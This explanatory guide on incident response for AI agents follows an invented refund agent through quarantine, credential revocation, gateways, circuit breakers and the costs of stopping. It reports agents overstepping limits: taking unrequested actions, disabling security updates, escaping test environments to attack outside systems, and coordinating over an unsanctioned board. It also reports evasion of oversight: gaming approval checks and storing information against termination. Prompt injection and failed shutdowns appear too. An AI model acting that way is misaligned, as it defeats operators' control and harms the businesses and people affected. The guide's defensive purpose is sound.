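# Incident response for autonomous AI agents: quarantine, revocation, replay and return to service

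## What an agent incident is and what has to be stopped

Incident response is the work an organisation does when one of its computer systems causes harm or comes under attack. Staff have to notice the problem, stop it, find out what happened, repair the damage and bring the system back into use. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call other programs and work towards a goal with little supervision. Operators often run many agents on one platform and can rarely switch the whole platform off when one agent misbehaves, so the response has to single out that agent. Quarantine cuts the agent off from everything it can affect while keeping its state for study. Revocation disables its credentials before they expire. Replay reruns a recorded session to learn why it went as it did. The operator must also repair whatever the agent changed and decide when the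 agent may return to service.

The figures from here on come from an invented example. A retailer runs 200 agents on one platform. One of them, the refund agent, handles refund requests and normally pays two refunds a minute. One day it begins paying 20 refunds a minute that no customer has requested, at $40 each, so the retailer loses $800 a minute. The refund agent has started three other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. It pays through a tool that 11 other agents also use, and it writes notes about customers that other agents read before they act.

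The obvious move is to kill the refund agent's main process. How much that achieves depends on what an agent consists of.

### The parts of an agent, and which of them outlive it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop that plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning, and it only takes in and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that builds the prompt, turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back and stores the agent's state. A tool is any function or outside service the agent can call, such as a payment interface or a database.

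Tools identify an agent by its credentials, and an agent tends to hold more of these than its operator remembers. Saul (2026), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, tells operators to catalogue execution roles, API keys, service accounts, trust relationships between services, and delegation tokens (credentials that let one program act on another's behalf). The agent's remaining parts are its stored memory, its sub-agents, and any work it has queued or scheduled.

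| Part | After the operator kills the main process | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does nothing more for this agent; goes on answering others | The model behind the refund agent |
| Harness | Stops, unless a supervising program restarts it | The loop that handles refund requests |
| Tools | Finish the calls they have accepted; still obey any valid credential | The payment tool, shared with 11 other agents |
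| Credentials | Stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them | The refund agent's key to the payment tool |
| Stored memory | Takes no action, but other agents still read it | The customer notes |
| Sub-agents | May run on as separate processes | Three of them |
| Queued work | Waits until another process carries it out | Refunds in line for payment |
| Scheduled work | Starts at its set time | A failed payment due for another try |

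Sub-agents warrant particular suspicion because they can do as much damage as the agent that started them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests of command-line agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned workspace if and only if its parent could. Stopping a background task by its identifier also proved unreliable. Gemini CLI lists background processes but has no tool for stopping them, and its identifiers point to a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself. A retailer's platform may well do better, but its operator would want to test that before an incident. Given these results, it is safest to assume that all three sub-agents can pay refunds.

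Queued work is harder to see. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a stop that appears to succeed but fails. A remote worker program serves two independent clients, A and B. A task for A places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a finished transaction. Deleting the worker would prevent this but would also destroy its legitimate work for B. The retailer has the same problem with its payment tool, because shutting it down would halt both the refunds and 11 agents that were not involved in the incident.

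Stopping an agent is difficult partly because cancellation is only a request. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, two standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, both leave it to the receiving side to try to stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, measured how far the stop controls in agent frameworks (the libraries developers use to build harnesses) fall short of what their names imply. Zhu and Wang, summarising work on such controls, list tasks that kept running after cancellation or past their own time limit, and steps that ran twice. In their own small test suite, which involved no real outside providers, an already scheduled action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and was refused in two runs that also put a barrier at the receiving service. The procedure in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), which is to cancel the tool calls in flight,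 revoke tokens, close sessions and write a final audit record, is therefore a sound checklist, but completing it does not prove that the agent has stopped.

An agent has been stopped when nothing can act with its permissions any longer. The exposure window runs from the first harmful action until no credential or process of the agent can act. Distributed systems engineers have an older method for a similar problem, called termination detection, which establishes that a computation spread over many machines has ended. They treat it as ended when every process is idle and no message is still in transit. As with agents, checking each machine separately is not enough, because a message may be on its way between two machines that both look idle. But this definition of "ended" does not work for agents. As Zhu and Wang point out, every process can be idle while a credential or a timer can still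 cause a payment, and a shared process can rightly stay busy on somebody else's authority.

Even that test doesn't cover stored memory, since memory never acts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between blocking an action, repairing a stored item and repairing what other agents derived from that item. Stopping the refund agent only blocks its actions. If the agent has written in a customer's notes that the shop owes her money, another agent may act on the note a week later.

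### Three causes that look the same at first

Suppose staff notice the refund agent issuing 20 refunds a minute. The cause may be an ordinary fault, such as an overnight update that marked thousands of settled requests as open, so the agent is paying them again as instructed. It may be prompt injection, in which an outsider sends a message containing text disguised as an order from the operator. Or the agent may be issuing the refunds without any instruction to do so, because its task is to keep complaints low and paying customers before they complain achieves that. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, published in May 2026, describes a similar case in which an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots.

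In the payment tool's log the three cases are identical. Each line shows a valid credential, a well-formed request and $40.

They differ later, when the operator looks for something to fix. An engineer can locate and correct a fault in a database, but a planted instruction may have spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that replacing the model does not end such an incident, and says investigators should also check startup prompts, plugins, stored summaries and memory databases. If nobody instructed the action, there may be no defect or planted text to find, and a fresh copy of the agent with the same goal may do the same thing again.

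The cause also affects which official guidance applies. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on agent incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed, and that compromise either the operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. Unauthorised financial transactions are one example it gives. A footnote excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model, because someone did direct those. The database fault doesn't meet the definition either, because the refund agent was following its operator's instructions, so only the third cause can produce a control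 incident.

The distinction is not always clear, because the definition doesn't depend on motive. A model that simply misreads the refund policy could qualify, as could one that has found a shortcut to its target. The larger problem for a responder is that the definition depends on the cause, which nobody knows in the first ten minutes, and the retailer loses money at the same rate whatever the cause is. A team that prepared only for control incidents would need a diagnosis before it could act. The retailer needs one way of stopping the refund agent that works for all three, and can decide afterwards what to call the incident and whom to notify.

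### The official stages of a response

The standard American reference for incident response is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, now in its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It organises incident response around six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy, knowing what the organisation runs and what threatens it, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Lessons feed back into all six as they emerge. The 2012 edition used a cycle of four phases (preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; post-incident activity). That model dated from a time when incidents were rare and teams usually finished with them in a day or two. NIST changed it because recovery now often takes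 weeks or months.

The stages fit agents well enough, but the publication's idea of an incident fits less well because each of its seven examples begins with an attacker. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) outlined the roles that AI might play in an incident, as a target, a deceiver, or a force multiplier for attackers or defenders. None of these roles covers an operator's own agent that does harm unprompted. In an abstract in the programme for NIST's workshop that month (NIST, 2026), Saul kept the older four phases but argued that each needs rethinking when the asset under attack is an autonomous agent.

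The October 2026 guidance attempts part of that. It followed disclosures over the summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others that their models had left test environments and broken into real organisations' systems (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). The agencies call their subject "super intelligence (SI) agents", which Johnson says is the term the government now prefers. Their ten voluntary practices fall into five stages. To prepare, an organisation should (1) build technical controls and (2) ready its staff and procedures. To detect, it should (3) monitor for unexpected activity and (4) check and protect the monitors. To respond, it should (5) collect, keep and analyse evidence and (6) mitigate and shut down the undesired activity. To recover, it should (7) verify and strengthen containment before agents resume.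 To report, it should (8) coordinate with those affected, (9) notify the government and (10) share information publicly. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they especially concern models that are not yet deployed or that run with reduced safeguards.

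A retailer with a refund agent is only marginally part of that audience. The agencies say the practices "may also apply to deployers", and in its press release the NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. Most of those listed apply easily to the retailer.

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States issued guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains. These priorities can slow service. For example, a retailer that held each refund for ten minutes before paying it could easily cancel a bad batch, but every honest customer would wait ten minutes longer. The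 guidance also recommends confining agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and an agent that pays out money on its own arguably falls outside that category.

### What responders find different

Much of ordinary incident response still applies to agents. Microsoft's security team recommends putting one person in command, escalating early without blame, and giving containment priority over investigation while the two run in parallel. But an agent's failure is harder to explain. In an ordinary incident, engineers trace a known path through the code, patch the defect, and rerun the same input to confirm the fix. An agent has no fixed path to trace. Its behaviour may come from training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's messages and retrieved documents acting together, and Microsoft advises teams to plan for investigations that narrow down the causes without isolating one.

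The fault also won't reliably repeat. The six agencies note that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and its context and environment vary. A clean test is therefore weak evidence that the agent works correctly. If the refund agent went wrong in one session out of 50, independently each time, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing no fault in 20 test sessions.

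Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them, as the same agencies warn. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within an hour in the first stage of a response. That may be adequate for many AI products, but in an hour the refund agent makes 1,200 payments totaling $48,000. Even if a responder reads the alert at once and finds the right switch in five minutes, the agent pays out another $4,000 in that time.

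## Preparing a platform so that one agent can be stopped

A responder can stop the refund agent in five minutes only if the retailer has prepared. The responder has to learn which agent is making the payments and who is responsible for it, then cut off that agent but not the 11 others that use the payment tool. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) tells operators to write a short-term containment plan for every AI system before they deploy it. The plan sets out what to do with the system while they look for the cause of a failure, which can take weeks. To carry out such a plan, the retailer needs the right records and controls in place.

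### An inventory with a named owner for every agent

*Agents layer*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a central registry that records each agent's capabilities, permissions, purpose, owner, version history and dependencies. For the refund agent, the dependencies would include the payment tool and the customer notes. A responder needs the owner's name first, because an alarm may give only an identifier such as "agent-117". Without that name, the responder must either stop an agent whose purpose is unknown or let it spend $800 a minute while they look for someone who knows. The owner may be unavailable, so the entry should also list a deputy and who may stop the agent if neither answers.

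Inventories go out of date. The six agencies' guidance of May 2026, also published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells operators to compare the registry periodically with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. This rule prevents an unregistered agent from making payments, but it also means a clerical error can stop a legitimate agent. A periodic comparison would also miss most sub-agents that run for only a few minutes, so the harness should register each one as it starts and record which agent started it.

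### A separate identity for each agent

A service account is a login that belongs to software instead of a person, and several programs often share one. If the 12 agents that use the payment tool share an account, the tool's log shows the same name for all of them, and revoking the account's key stops all 12. If each agent has its own identity, the operator can identify the refund agent's actions in the log and revoke only its key. AWS also recommends keeping agents' identities separate from people's, so that investigators can tell whether an agent or an employee acted.

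The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It warns that attackers can steal long-lived or shared keys and use them to pose as a trusted agent. An AWS service follows this principle. Its central directory gives each registered agent a unique identity, and its token store prevents one agent from retrieving another's tokens.

The separation between agents may not extend beyond the platform. If the retailer has a single account with its payment provider, the provider cannot tell which agent is paying, so it cannot block the refund agent alone. The retailer then has to tell its agents apart before the call leaves its own systems.

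### A gateway that can refuse one agent

A tool gateway is a service that receives every tool call and can log, allow or refuse it. With a gateway, the retailer needs only one rule to refuse every call from the refund agent, and the other 11 agents keep access to the payment tool. Without a gateway, the operator has to change settings at every tool the refund agent can reach, or shut down the payment tool for everyone.

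The rule only works if agents cannot bypass the gateway. Only the gateway should hold the payment key, and the network should block direct connections. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting agents to a strict list of permitted network destinations where possible and routing the traffic they need through a monitored gateway. They also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so the retailer should look for other routes to the payment tool before an agent finds one.

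The gateway also has to check every call afresh. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a customer-support system that grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps using its stored permissions, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Stored permissions would defeat a quarantine in the same way, because a gateway that reused an earlier "allow" decision would let a quarantined refund agent keep making payments.

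Sub-agents also make an agent harder to stop. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing authorisation systems typically judge a request by its most recent caller. A rule blocking the refund agent would then miss a refund paid by one of its sub-agents. Tallam's design attaches the whole chain of delegation to each request and gives each agent in the chain less authority than the one before it. The retailer could then refuse any request with the refund agent anywhere in its chain.

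Such checks need not slow agents down much. In Tallam's reference implementation, a policy decision took less than ten microseconds, while a model call lasts seconds. But that figure covers only the core of the policy engine. A real gateway would add a network trip, and Tallam leaves testing on a full live system to later work.

A gateway can also break. Tallam's design fails closed, meaning that an action goes ahead only if every relevant check approves it, so a gateway outage would halt all 200 agents. A gateway that failed open would keep them working, but it would also let the refund agent make payments. The retailer might have the gateway fail closed for tools whose effects are hard to reverse, such as payments, and fail open for product searches.

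### Logs and backups that agents cannot alter

An agent can destroy evidence without intending to hide anything. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it to. The directorate recommends running agents in isolated parts of the network with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a human approves it.

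On the retailer's platform, the gateway can write the log under an identity that no agent holds. Tallam's design also makes the log tamper-evident, so a reader can detect a change, but this does not restore missing entries. If the refund agent had deleted the payment log, the retailer would have to use its customers' requests and the provider's records to work out which refunds were false.

Backups need the same protection. NIST, NSA and CISA list clean recovery baselines, which are saved copies of a system in a known good state, among the basic preparations. If the refund agent can write to both the customer notes and their backups, restoring a backup may bring back the false notes. A protected copy is little use if it was made after the fault began, so the retailer should keep copies from several different days.

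### Bulkheads and cells

A runaway agent can also harm its neighbours before anyone notices it, by using up the resources they share. Engineers of distributed systems limit this kind of damage with bulkheads, named after the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* describes how one unresponsive service can cause calls to healthy services to fail. A program that calls the unresponsive service may hold on to a connection while it waits, and as more calls arrive, the connections run out.

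Suppose the retailer's 200 agents share 200 workers, the processes that carry out tool calls, and each worker handles one call at a time. The refund agent attempts its 20 refunds a minute, but the payment provider stops answering, and each call occupies a worker for ten minutes before timing out. By Little's law, the number of calls in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by how long each one lasts. Within ten minutes, the refund agent therefore occupies 20 × 10 = 200 workers, and no other agent can call any tool.

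AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) applies the bulkhead idea to a whole service. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own workers, queues and data, and shares no state with other cells. A simple router sends each request to the right cell. Suppose the retailer divides its platform into 20 cells, each with ten agents and ten workers. The refund agent now fills the workers in its own cell within 30 seconds, and the other nine agents in that cell stop. The ten agents in the cell are 5 per cent of the platform, and the 190 agents in other cells keep running.

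Dividing the platform into cells reduces the average number of interruptions from runaway agents, because each case interrupts fewer agents and the number of agents stays the same. If each of the retailer's 200 agents has a 1 per cent chance of running away in a given month, the retailer should expect two cases a month with or without cells. Those two cases would cause 400 interruptions to agents in a single pool and 20 in cells of ten. Cells do not reduce the average impact of faults in their own equipment because, as AWS acknowledges, a system with more cells has proportionally more failures, each with proportionally less impact.

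Smaller cells limit the spread of an incident better but need more spare capacity. Suppose an agent occasionally needs five extra workers, and no more than two agents do so at the same time. A single pool needs ten spare workers. Workers cannot move between separate cells, so each cell needs at least five spares of its own.

| Arrangement | Agents one runaway can starve, itself included | Spare workers | Total workers |
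|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of 200 | 200 (100%) | 10 | 210 |
| 5 cells of 40 | 40 (20%) | 25 | 225 |
| 20 cells of 10 | 10 (5%) | 100 | 300 |
| 200 cells of 1 | 1 (0.5%) | 1,000 | 1,200 |

On these figures, going from one pool to 20 cells takes 43 per cent more workers, and a cell would still run short if two of its agents needed extra workers at once. AWS points out that a service with 30 machines can be divided into cells without adding any. That keeps costs down but leaves each cell with less spare capacity. The router also adds a step to every request, and staff have to update and monitor 20 copies of the platform instead of one. One benefit of updating cell by cell is that a faulty change to the agents' instructions would reach ten agents before the rest.

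Limits on each agent are a cheaper, partial substitute. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends tracking and limiting each agent's use of the shared model, and giving high-priority agents separate infrastructure. The retailer could similarly limit its refund agent to four refunds a minute. This would cut its possible loss from $800 a minute to $160, and in the case of the silent provider the agent would hold 40 workers instead of 200. Some customers would wait longer for their money on busy days.

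The bulkhead method assumes that compartments have little in common, which is a poor assumption for agents. AWS states that cells were never intended to handle failures in their dependencies. The retailer's 20 cells may all call the same model, so an outage or a faulty new version would affect all of them. The payment tool serves 12 agents and each cell holds only ten, so at least two cells depend on it. False text can also spread between cells without overloading anything, for example through notes in a shared customer database.

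Dividing the platform by customer would help with the notes. Each cell would hold the records of 5 per cent of customers and have its own refund agent, so stopping one agent would halt refunds only for those customers. Stopping the retailer's only refund agent halts refunds for everyone, however small its cell.

The router is also shared, and AWS calls it a single point of failure that must stay as simple as possible. AWS recommends an override table for the router that can force particular traffic into a chosen cell, for example to quarantine it. The retailer could keep an empty cell ready for this.

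### Automated quarantine and how it goes wrong

AWS also has guidance on quarantining agents without waiting for a person, in AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. The operator picks measures that suit each agent, such as refunds per minute, and records their normal range. When a measure departs far enough from that range, software carries out a fixed sequence:

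1. It saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. It attaches a policy to the agent's role that denies every action, while keeping the role itself for investigators.
3. It notifies the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they activate their circuit breakers.

A circuit breaker, another method from distributed systems, stops a program from calling a service that has failed and switches it to a fallback. For the retailer, the fallback could be sending refund requests to staff.

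AWS names five common mistakes. Some operators monitor only infrastructure, such as processor load, which may barely change when an agent pays 20 refunds a minute. Others turn on anomaly detection before establishing what is normal, and then get false alarms or miss real anomalies. Relying on people to impose the quarantine can leave the agent running for hours, and three hours would cost the retailer $144,000. Stopping the process without revoking its credentials allows the agent to restart with the same identity and permissions. Finally, operators who save nothing before the quarantine lose evidence from the agent's memory and sessions.

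The AWS sequence avoids the last mistake, but because the software saves the agent's state first, the refund agent keeps paying during the save. A save that took 90 seconds would cost $1,200. A gateway rule could block the agent's payments before the save without destroying any of that state. AWS does not include this step, but it would be worth adding for an agent that spends money.

Automation will sometimes stop an agent that is doing its job. For example, a product recall could bring in 20 genuine refund requests a minute. AWS suggests baselines that adapt to normal variation, which reduces false alarms. However, an agent that went wrong slowly enough might shift its own baseline. AWS also recommends requiring more than one person to authorise the agent's return. This guards against a hasty restart, but after a false alarm the agent stays stopped until those people are available.

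The quarantine software has to work when much of the platform does not, so it should not run on workers that the refund agent can fill. Quarantining an agent also means changing a setting, which is the job of the control plane. AWS's advice on cells is to rely during recovery on the data plane, which handles requests, because control planes fail more often. If the control plane is down, a gateway that keeps its rules in memory will go on enforcing them, but nobody can use the control plane to add a rule against the refund agent. The retailer needs a second way to add one, such as a command that staff can run on the gateway itself.

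### Drills and response times

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set severity criteria in advance and to run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. AWS recommends quarterly containment tests that check isolation, circuit breakers and evidence capture. At In-Q-Tel, where Brennen heads applied research, staff run 60-minute role-playing exercises about a fictional AI system. Such an exercise can reveal that two managers each believe the other decides when to stop an agent. The retailer also needs technical drills, because role-playing cannot show whether a revoked key still works.

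For a technical drill, the retailer could set up a test agent with a payment account that moves no real money. The agent starts sub-agents, queues some refunds for later and begins paying 20 refunds a minute. Nobody warns the staff on duty, and the agent's registered owner is unreachable. Once the staff believe they have stopped the agent, an observer restarts its process to see whether it can still pay, and checks that the other agents sharing the payment tool kept working throughout.

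Rehearsal scenarios should include ordinary faults. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95 per cent of which involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before language-model agents were in wide use, so the share may be different now. The finding is still a good reason to rehearse a database update that reopens settled requests as well as a planted instruction.

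Time to detect is the part of the exposure window before the first alarm, and time to contain is the part after it. Time to restore runs from the end of the window until the agent is back in service. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes a Time-to-Contain measure among the metrics that operators can compute from agents' traces, which are ordered records of what the agents received and did.

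A team timing how long it takes to contain an agent can easily stop the clock too early. Suppose the test agent makes its first false refund at 10:00, the alarm sounds at 10:02, and the gateway starts refusing the agent's calls at 10:05. By then the agent has paid 100 refunds, and a queue has accepted another 12, the last of which goes out at 10:09. A team that stops the clock when the gateway rule takes effect will record three minutes instead of the correct seven. In a real incident, the queued refunds would have raised the loss from $4,000 to $4,480.

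The retailer will find little to compare its drill times with. AWS, Brennen and the Australian Signals Directorate all recommend tests or exercises, but none of them gives results from one. AWS promises isolation "within minutes" but gives no measurements to support that target. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related engineering, and found 11 on attacks, 12 on defences and only two on operations. It judged the research weak on revoking agents' capabilities, which is one of the things a drill would test.

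Until others publish results, the retailer must rely on its own, and four drills a year produce few. If a quarantine mechanism failed one time in five, independently each time, it would pass all four drills in about 41 per cent of years. Software can run the technical part of the drill every week, which would almost certainly expose such a fault within the year. The quarterly drills can then be used to test the people.

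## Deciding how much to stop, and who decides

When the alarm sounds for the refund agent, the responder on duty knows from drills how to cut it off, but not whether to. The agent is paying refunds at ten times its usual rate, which could mean a fault or a busy day after a product recall. The responder has to choose between a full stop and something milder, and decide whether the other 199 agents can keep working. They also need to know whether they have the authority to decide.

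### Levels of restriction

Stopping an agent abruptly can itself do harm. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents while they run, gives the example of a trading agent stopped between two trades, the second of which would have protected its owner against losses on the first. It proposes four levels of containment. At the mildest, the agent keeps working while software records more of its activity and a person checks its riskiest decisions. At the second, it may finish its current task but not plan another. At the third, it loses some kinds of tool or gets read-only versions of them. At the strongest, it runs in a closed environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results.

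The retailer can use a finer scale:

| Level | What changes | Sign that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Staff see more of what the agent does | A measure drifts from normal, but nobody has found any harm |
| Rate limit | The agent works more slowly | Each action looks legitimate, but there are too many |
| Read-only tools | The agent can look things up but change nothing | Its changes are doubtful, but its answers are still useful |
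| Human approval | Staff confirm each risky action | Some actions are wrong, and a person can tell which |
| One tool withdrawn | The agent keeps its other tools | All the harm passes through one tool |
| Pause | The agent takes no new steps but keeps its state and credentials | Nobody understands its behaviour, and no harm is continuing by another route |
| Quarantine | The agent can affect nothing outside itself | Harm passes through several tools, or sub-agents may be involved |
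| Termination | The agent's processes end, and unsaved state is lost | Quarantine is not holding, or staff have saved all they need |

The order is approximate. Human approval lets some payments through where read-only access would block them all, but it needs staff. At 20 refunds a minute, a single clerk would have three seconds for each. Checking actions one at a time can also miss the pattern they form. A $40 refund to a customer who once complained may look reasonable, but 1,200 of them in an hour do not. OpenAI had a related problem with a model it used internally for long tasks, and warned that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to get around it. The company paused its use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

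A responder does not have to try the milder levels first. For the retailer's refund agent, quarantine seems the right choice. Ten minutes of closer watching would cost the retailer $8,000 if the fault is real. Withdrawing the payment tool would address all the known harm and still let the agent tell customers where their refunds stand, but the agent also has three sub-agents that can probably pay refunds, and it writes notes that other agents act on.

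There is little evidence on how well the milder levels work. Wang and colleagues tested their framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, using one language model to write the agents' logs and another to judge the results. The framework detected 99.8 per cent of the violations but blocked only 58 per cent of the attempts as they happened. The tests included no live agents, so the retailer should check in its own drills that an agent with read-only tools cannot write.

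### Circuit breakers

A gateway with a circuit breaker can apply a restriction without waiting for anyone. While the breaker is closed, it lets every call through and counts failures. If there are too many failures within a set time, it opens and refuses all calls. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. It closes again if these succeed, and reopens for another waiting period if they fail. The terms come from electrical circuits and can confuse people who work with gateways, because a gateway that "fails closed" refuses calls, while a closed breaker allows them.

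Suppose the retailer puts a breaker between the refund agent and the payment tool. The breaker opens when five refunds within a minute match no customer request, waits ten minutes, and then allows three trial refunds. The faulty agent reaches the limit in 15 seconds, after paying out $200. The breaker allows trial refunds five times over the rest of the hour, and the agent pays three false refunds each time, for another $600. The retailer loses $800 in the hour instead of $48,000.

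A standard breaker counts errors and timeouts, which are signs that a service has failed. Here the service works and the program calling it is at fault, so each false refund goes through without an error. The retailer has to count something else, and no count works in every case. If the breaker counts refunds that match no request, it will stay closed when a database update has reopened thousands of settled requests, because every false refund will match one. A breaker that counts all refunds would open in that case, but it would also open during a product recall.

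The half-open state depends on another assumption, that the problem may go away by itself. An overloaded service often recovers when calls stop arriving, but pausing an agent does not remove an instruction planted in its memory. Three trial calls are also far too few to catch an agent that goes wrong only occasionally.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework concerned mainly with catastrophes, limits the use of breakers for a similar reason. Automatic breakers that reset quickly suit accidents in which systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, because separating the systems ends the trouble. Stock exchanges halt trading on this principle when prices fall sharply. If an AI system actively resists control, Gruetzemacher instead recommends deliberate measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

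The retailer does not yet know which kind of problem it has, so it can let the breaker open automatically but require a person to move it to half-open. Gruetzemacher adds that a breaker should disconnect if its own mechanism fails, so a broken breaker should block the retailer's refunds.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose stopping the refund agent costs the retailer $150 a minute in staff time and lost orders, and checking whether the alarm is real takes five minutes. If the responder stops the agent before checking, the retailer loses $750 whether or not the alarm is real. If the responder lets it run during the check, the retailer loses nothing if the alarm is false and $4,000 if it is real.

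Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real. Letting the agent run has an expected cost of $800 × *p* a minute, so stopping it is cheaper when

800 × *p* > 150, or *p* > 0.1875.

The responder should therefore stop the agent if the alarm is more than about 19 per cent likely to be real. This threshold does not depend on how long the check takes, because both costs grow at a steady rate.

Nobody can estimate such a probability well in the first minute, but past alarms give a rough guide. If 200 agents produce two real cases a month, stopping an agent at every alarm is worthwhile with up to eight false alarms a month. At eight, 20 per cent of alarms are real, and at nine the share falls to 18 per cent. This assumes that every agent has the same costs as the refund agent and that the alarm catches both real cases.

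Some designers of monitoring software weigh the two errors differently. When records of an agent's actions arrive too late to be put in order, MI9 is designed to risk missing a violation rather than halt legitimate work by mistake. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that a mistaken halt often costs more. That may be true of a bank's trading agent, but for the refund agent, a missed fault costs more than five times as much per minute as a mistaken stop.

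A milder restriction raises the threshold for a full stop, because less money remains at risk. With a limit of four refunds a minute, a real fault costs at most $160 a minute. If the limit costs nothing, a full stop at $150 a minute saves money only when the probability of a fault is above about 94 per cent. In practice, false refunds may use up the limit and keep genuine customers waiting. The retailer then loses the $150 as well, and the threshold falls to 150/310, or about 48 per cent. During a recall, the limit would also delay many honest customers. Even so, a rate limit is a good choice when the responder seriously doubts the alarm.

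Halting all 200 agents costs $6,000 a minute, which is what 7.5 agents would lose if each had the refund agent's fault. A general halt is therefore worth its cost only if the expected number of agents with that fault is above 7.5. The expected number can be that high even when probably only one agent has the fault. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that last night's model update gave all 200 agents the fault, and that otherwise only the refund agent has it. The expected number is then 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 1, or about 11, so a general halt is worth its cost.

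That result depends heavily on the assumption that each faulty agent would lose $800 a minute. Most of the retailer's agents cannot pay anyone. If a faulty agent lost only $100 a minute on average, the expected number would have to exceed 60.

These sums also leave out irreversible harm. Suppose the refund agent could delete customer records that would cost $1 million to rebuild, and that during a real fault there was a one-in-100 chance each minute that it would delete them. That would add $10,000 a minute to the expected cost of a real fault and lower the threshold for stopping from 19 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Some losses, such as the exposure of a customer's medical purchases, have no reliable price. The retailer should decide in advance that any credible alarm about such a loss is enough to stop the agent.

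The visible loss may also be only part of the total. Staff see 20 refunds a minute because the payment log records them, but they do not yet know what the agent has written in the customer notes. The harm from stopping the agent can be uncertain too. It may increase after an hour, when the staff covering for the agent fall behind, or immediately, if the agent was halfway through a task it should not leave unfinished.

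### When to stop more than one agent

A responder has to estimate how many other agents share the fault while the refund agent's case is still unclear. Four questions help with this estimate, and the answer to each also suggests which agents to stop.

**Do other agents run the same model version?** If agents with unrelated tasks begin to misbehave soon after a model update, the update is a likely cause. The retailer could then return all its agents to the earlier version, which would probably cost much less than halting them. This works only if the supplier still offers the earlier version and that version lacks the fault.

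**Do they use the same tool or credential?** If the payment tool gives the refund agent wrong information about which requests are open, it may also mislead the 11 other agents that use it. The retailer can withdraw the tool from all 12 and leave the other 188 alone. A shared credential poses a different danger, because anyone who has stolen it can keep using it after the refund agent stops.

**Have the agents exchanged messages?** Responders should check what the refund agent actually wrote, including the customer notes, and who read it. A diagram of permitted connections is poor evidence because agents can communicate in ways the platform was not designed to allow. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to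 be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the environments involved.

**Are copies running elsewhere?** The retailer may have a second refund agent in a test system or another region, with the same instructions and a working key. Text an agent left behind can matter as much as a running copy, because another agent that finds it can take up the work. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes posts in which agents stored information in case someone terminated individual agents.

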